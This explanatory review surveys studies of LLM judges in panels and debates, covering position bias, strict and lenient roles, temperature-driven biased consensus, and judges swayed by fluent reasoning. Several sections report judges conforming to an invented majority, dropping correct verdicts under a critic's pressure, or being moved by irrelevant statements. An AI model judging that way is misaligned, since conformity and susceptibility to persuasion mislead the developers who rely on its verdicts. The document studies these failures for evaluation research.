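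The critic without position bias uses PINE, which changes how a model processes its input so that neither answer comes first. With this critic, both judges were about as consistent on MT-Bench as they were alone, or slightly more so. On CALM-Alignment, Llama-3.3-70B stayed below its starting point of 0.823, at 0.788. A critic unaffected by order probably tends to raise the same objections in both orders, and so pushes the judge towards the same answer each time. But the study reports no debates with an ordinary Qwen1.5-32B as critic, so it may be that this older model was less persuasive than the other critics.

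Meta-judges, which read separate judgments from two to four models, did better. Their consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's. It tended to fall when they read two judgments and often rose when they read four. GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 79.3% of CALM-Alignment pairs when judging alone, and on 85.4% when basing its verdict on four judgments.

Adding the PINE agent's judgment to the set made little difference, and meta-judges did not select it more often than the others. They could hardly have recognised its advantage, because a single judgment doesn't show whether the agent would have reached the same verdict with the answers in the other order.

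### Panels and debates on the same test

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested panels and debates with SAGE, where lower instability means fewer contradictions when the answers are swapped. A panel of three strong models, led by Gemini-2.5-Pro, had an instability of 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.250 for its best member. A panel of three weaker models reached 0.400, compared with 0.415. The weaker panel improved slightly more on the easy set, from 0.133 to 0.116. Voting cancels only the errors that the members don't share, which may be why the gains are small.

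The researchers ran the debates using the ChatEval method, with a single model playing a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. The results varied by model.

| Model | Easy set, alone | Easy set, debate | Hard set, alone | Hard set, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.129 | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.180 | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.518 |

The study concludes that debates often hurt, and its discussion of the results doesn't mention that debate made Qwen3-30B more consistent on the hard set. That improvement may not be real. In the study's main results, the same model has an instability of 0.413 on the hard set when it judges alone. The higher figure of 0.649 matches its result in a different test, where it had to give a verdict without an explanation. If that version served as the baseline, the debate was more consistent than the model judging alone without explanations, but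 less consistent than the model judging alone with them.

The researchers also tried one round of debate instead of two, a member of the general public in place of the psychologist, and agents that write at the same time. Every version was less consistent than the judge without a debate.

### How a strict role lowers the scores

*Beyond Consensus* tests whether discussion brings judges' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to people's. A strict agent and a lenient agent, both running on the same model, first score a text separately. Over four more rounds, each reads the other's scores and the reasons for them, and may revise its own scores. The final score is the average of the two agents' scores.

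The study used six models, GPT-4o-mini and five from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, to score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval. The table gives the averages for the essays. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Design | Error | Rank correlation with people | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 |
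| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 |
| Debate, neutral roles | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 |
| The same debate with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 |

People gave the essays an average score of 3.49. On the summaries, the error was 0.682 for a single judge, 0.813 for the debate between strict and lenient agents, and 0.687 for a debate with neutral roles.

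The strict role dominated the debate. On the essays, a strict judge alone scored 0.754 below people on average, and a lenient judge alone scored 0.086 above them. Averaging the two without discussion would give a result 0.334 below people. The debate ended 0.589 below, so the lenient agent must have changed its scores more than the strict one did.

*Beyond Consensus* also reports that the lenient prompt has only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. That comparison overstates the difference because it measures both effects from the human average, and the ordinary judge already scores below that average. Relative to the ordinary judge, the strict prompt lowers essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raises them by 0.23.

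The prompts may explain why the strict agent wins the argument. It starts by assuming that the essay has flaws, and it may credit only strengths that it can verify in the text. The lenient agent must lower any high score it gave without evidence and accept any criticism that identifies a real flaw. A critic can nearly always point to a real flaw in a student's essay, but it is much harder to prove that an argument is well organised. The rules therefore favour the strict agent, even though both agents must base their claims on the text.

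Hiding the agents' scores from each other increased the error and widened the average gap between their final scores from 0.176 to 0.385 points. If the strict agent's low scores had pulled the lenient agent's down through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, hiding them should have reduced the error. *Beyond Consensus* interprets this as a sign that scores help the agents coordinate. Scores may also show how serious a criticism is, since an agent that reads only a list of faults can't tell whether the other agent still thought the essay deserved a 3.

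The study attributes the loss of agreement with people mainly to the roles rather than the discussion. The roles can explain the errors, but not the rank correlations. A strict judge working alone gave much lower scores but ranked the essays about as well as the ordinary judge, while a debate with neutral roles kept scores near the ordinary level but ranked the essays less well. The strict role seems to lower all the scores, while the exchange of judgments disturbs their order. A developer who knows about the shift can correct it by adding a constant to every score, but that doesn't restore the order, which is what matters when ranking models.

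Averages also hide large differences between models. On the essays, debate between strict and lenient agents raised GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.518 to 1.207 and left Gemma-3-27B's practically unchanged. The two Qwen3.5-27B agents finished only 0.002 points apart, but their scores were far too low, and their error of 1.281 was the largest of the six.

### Why ChatEval found that roles help

These results seem to contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT agents matched people's choices more often with different roles than with identical ones. One reason may be that ChatEval's agents compared two answers in that test. A harsh agent that takes a point off both answers still ranks them in the same order, so most of its severity cancels out. Its severity doesn't cancel out when it scores one text at a time. The kind of role also differed. Agents playing a psychologist and a scientist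 may notice different things about an answer, whereas a strict and a lenient agent can find the same faults and differ only in how many points they deduct for them.

ChatEval's small advantage also depended on how the agents took turns. When they wrote at the same time, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 55.0%, and they gave just one more correct verdict out of 80 than a single judge. Chan and colleagues corrected for the order of the answers in all their main comparisons, so their results don't show whether debate made the agents more sensitive to that order, as it did on SAGE.

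### When the agents share a bias

Even without misleading roles, a debate can fail because its members make the same mistakes. If three copies of a model all slightly prefer longer answers, each will see two others confirm its view. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation adapted from the physics of magnets. With two options, and in slightly simplified notation, it is

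m′ = tanh((λzm + h + b) / T)

Here m is the agents' average choice, from −1 if all pick one option to 1 if all pick the other, and m′ is the average after the next round. λ is the strength of conformity, and z is the number of other agents each one sees. h is the pull of the right answer, and b is the agents' shared bias. T is the sampling temperature, which adds randomness. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

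Suppose two answers are equally good, so h is 0, and the agents have a slight bias of 0.1 towards the first. Let λz be 0.5. At a temperature of 1, about 55% of the agents choose the first answer before discussion, and the share levels off at 60%. At a temperature of 0.25, 69% choose it before discussion, 91% after one round and 98% after two. The behaviour changes roughly where λz/T passes 1, because above that point agreement among the agents builds faster than randomness breaks it up.

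Okawa then had six copies of GPT-3.5 debate pairs of MT-Bench answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At temperatures below 0.5, the group soon came to strongly prefer GPT-3.5's answers, and it agreed less with people than at higher temperatures. Groups of GPT-4 agents showed the same trend, but favoured GPT-4's answers.

A low temperature makes a single judge more repeatable, but it also makes copies of that judge more likely to turn a small bias into a unanimous one. Mixing agents set to different high temperatures reduced the self-preference and improved agreement with people. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek also weakened biased consensus, though Okawa tested that mixture only on choices with no right answer.

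Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judges from seven providers decide whether pieces of code were correct. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts, then went through three rounds in which each read the other six judges' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. On the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

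Shu repeated the first round under other conditions to find out what caused the agreement. When each judge reconsidered the code without seeing any other verdict, the rise in unanimity was 79.6% as large as in the full debate. When the judges saw the others' verdicts but not their reasons, it was 91.5% as large. Most of the increase therefore occurred without the judges exchanging reasons, and much of it without their seeing each other's verdicts. The judges seem to shift in the same direction when they reconsider, although the experiment doesn't show why.

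Some judges also conformed to the majority. In another condition, Shu showed the judges invented verdicts with standard justifications, and 89.5% of the verdict changes were toward the invented majority.

### When a bad argument persuades

An agent can also abandon a correct verdict because another agent argues well for a wrong one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured how much fluent reasoning affects a judge. They gave ten models a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that led to the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct.

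Qwen3-8B answered one set of factual questions and got only 23.2% right. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it. It used the reasoning to find mistakes, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But the share of correct answers it rejected also rose, from about 9% to about 44%. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every judge accepted more answers than it did without reasoning.

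On easy questions, a judge that accepts answers too readily can appear to improve. On a set of school maths problems where 94% of the answers were right, reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. It accepted 99% of the answers after reading the reasoning, and accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 94%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers when the reasoning flowed naturally, 39.2% when four such statements were added at the end, and 18.4% when they were added at the beginning. The statements did not affect whether the answers were right, so GPT-4o was responding partly to how well the text read.

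This experiment involved no debate, and the judges read an answer's own reasoning, not another judge's. But a judge in a debate does much the same thing when it reads a critic's case. The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. With the same judge and the same instruction to disagree, a Llama-3.3-70B critic lowered the judge's consistency after a swap by about 2 points, and a DeepSeek-V3 critic lowered it by about 18. DeepSeek-V3 may have argued better, or it may just have followed the instruction more closely.

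In Shu's experiment, by contrast, adding excerpts of reasoning to the other judges' verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The excerpts were short, though, and a judge already shown that the majority disagrees with it may change its verdict without an argument.

### The best case for debate

Debate is most likely to help when the judges can check each other's arguments. They can check a claim that a function crashes by looking at the line in question, but they can only agree or disagree with a claim that an essay lacks warmth. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which debate improved results in maths, fact-checking, medical decisions and summaries of code. It also warns that more rounds can entrench early errors.

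Debate can also supply information that the judge lacks. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. The judge answered questions about the article more accurately after a debate than when it answered directly. On tasks where the debaters had no such advantage, the results were mixed. In most debates between judges, all the agents see the same question and two answers, so no agent has information that the others lack.

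Debate can improve accuracy only slightly even when the answers are checkable. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, one agent answered 90.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and a seven-agent debate that ended by majority answered 92.6% correctly. The debate generated almost six times as many tokens. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy was 77.0% for one agent and 75.4% for seven. On questions about contracts, it fell from 83.4% to 80.2%.

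In *Beyond Consensus*, discussion improved judging most for Qwen3.5-27B with neutral roles. The model's error fell from 0.938 to 0.864 on the essays and from 0.799 to 0.734 on the summaries, and its rank correlations with people rose slightly on both. Gemma-3-27B, a model of similar size, hardly changed. Neutral discussion can therefore help some judges with subjective scoring, but developers would have to test it on the model they plan to use.

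### What independent votes preserve

When judges vote without reading one another's verdicts, a split vote suggests that the verdict may be wrong. Before any discussion, the majority of Shu's seven judges was right on 65.3% of the pieces of code with a four-to-three split and on 85.5% of the rest. A developer could send the close cases to a person or run more tests on them. On the 291 pieces of code that remained in every round, about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter before discussion, but after three rounds of debate every wrong verdict was unanimous.

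A split vote also allows outside evidence to change the result. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the outcome of running the code on a fifth of its test cases. With seven votes, replacing one can change the majority only if the vote is four to three. Replacing each judge's vote in turn on each of the 291 pieces of code gave 2,037 replacements. Before the debate, eight of them changed the panel's verdict, and all eight corrected an error. After one, two or three rounds of debate, no replacement changed the verdict.

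Those eight corrections concern only two pieces of code, so the direct benefit was tiny, though the sample probably understates it. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 pieces because at least one judge gave an unreadable verdict, and the dropped pieces were mostly the disputed ones. Of the 277 that dropped out in the first round of debate, 31.1% had begun with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Shu recommends running such checks before the judges see one another's verdicts or even reconsider their own.

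Independent voting also has a drawback, because it ignores the quality of the reasons, as in the median function example. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, measured the resulting loss of correct answers on competition maths problems. Small reasoning models attempted each problem several times. At least one attempt had the right answer in 83.6% of cases, but a majority vote chose it in only 72.2%.

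Their remedy lets models weigh the reasons without seeing which answer is popular. It keeps one solution for each distinct answer and rewrites these solutions in the same plain style, so that no answer gains an advantage from being more common or better written. Each model then picks an answer. If the models disagree, each sees the case again, with its chosen answer shown once and the strongest rival shown twice.

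This second look uses the pressure to conform as a test. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices under this pressure, but only 19.1% of their right ones. Simply asking again or reversing the order of the answers separated right from wrong choices less well. The method then favours answers that at least one model kept under pressure and that most models support in the second look. On average, it was more accurate than majority voting and the other practical methods that Lee and colleagues tried. It also improved the final answers when they applied it to the record of an ordinary debate.
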